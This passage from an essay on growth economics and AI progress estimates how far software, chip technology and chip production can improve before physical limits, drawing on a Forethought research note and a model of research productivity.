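where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and c is a constant. If θ is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and each doubling of A takes 2^θ times as long as the one before. Bloom and colleagues put θ at about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the whole economy. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would then take 15% longer than the last for chips and about eight times as long for the economy. Neither has a ceiling in this equation, but neither is exponential.

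Growth has stayed exponential because the number of researchers kept rising. Researchers, whether human or artificial, need matter and energy, which weakens the argument that better ideas can sustain growth when both are fixed, even if the supply of ideas is endless.

AI could change the result, because better software can also supply more researchers. If S rises in proportion to A, growth speeds up when θ is below one and slows down when it is above one. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates that AI research labour grows about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold. If both rates are steady, θ for AI software is about 0.93. However, the paper's ranges allow anything from 0.3 to 2.7, and this calculation ignores the extra hardware that researchers had. So it is unclear whether software could speed up its own improvement. If it could, the speed-up would last only until software neared whatever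 limit it has.

### How much room is left?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to estimate these limits in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They measure progress in effective compute, where halving the operations a program needs counts the same as doubling the hardware.

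| Source of growth | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹³ times, with a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁷ |
| Chip technology | About 100 times for today's kind of chip, or 10⁶ times near the Landauer limit |
| Chip production | About 10⁵ times using energy captured on Earth, and another 10⁹ times using all the Sun's output |

Together these allow an increase of about 10²⁴ on Earth and 10³³ in the solar system, or roughly 80 and 110 doublings.

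Davidson and colleagues base their software figure on the brain. They estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ operations, and they assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ to train. If an operation is equally useful in both, software could improve by a factor of 10⁵ just by matching the brain's efficiency. They multiply this by another 10⁴ to 10¹² because people spend little of their lives on focused study and because evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn.

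The top of this range looks too high. A 10¹⁷-fold improvement would mean learning as much as an adult in 10¹² operations, too few to set each of the brain's roughly 860 trillion synapses even once. The middle estimate allows about 12 operations per synapse. An ideal learner might need far fewer connections than a brain, so this does not rule the estimates out, but none of them is as firm as a limit derived from the laws of physics.

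In an industrial explosion, robots would build factories that build more robots. Supporters of the idea expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold before robots can reproduce themselves. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output went into new factories, the stock of factories would double in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to one. Later doublings could be faster as people learned to make smaller and cheaper machines. But 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power only about 10¹⁴ robots at 100 watts each, which is 30 doublings from a start of 100,000. An industrial explosion would use more matter and energy very quickly, so it is not evidence that growth can continue without more of them.

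Software and hardware could well reach their limits at about the same time. If software improves 3-fold a year, a 10¹³-fold improvement would take 27 years. If chip technology and production together keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the 10¹¹-fold growth remaining on Earth would take 28 years. If software improved 60-fold a year, it would reach its limit in just over seven years.
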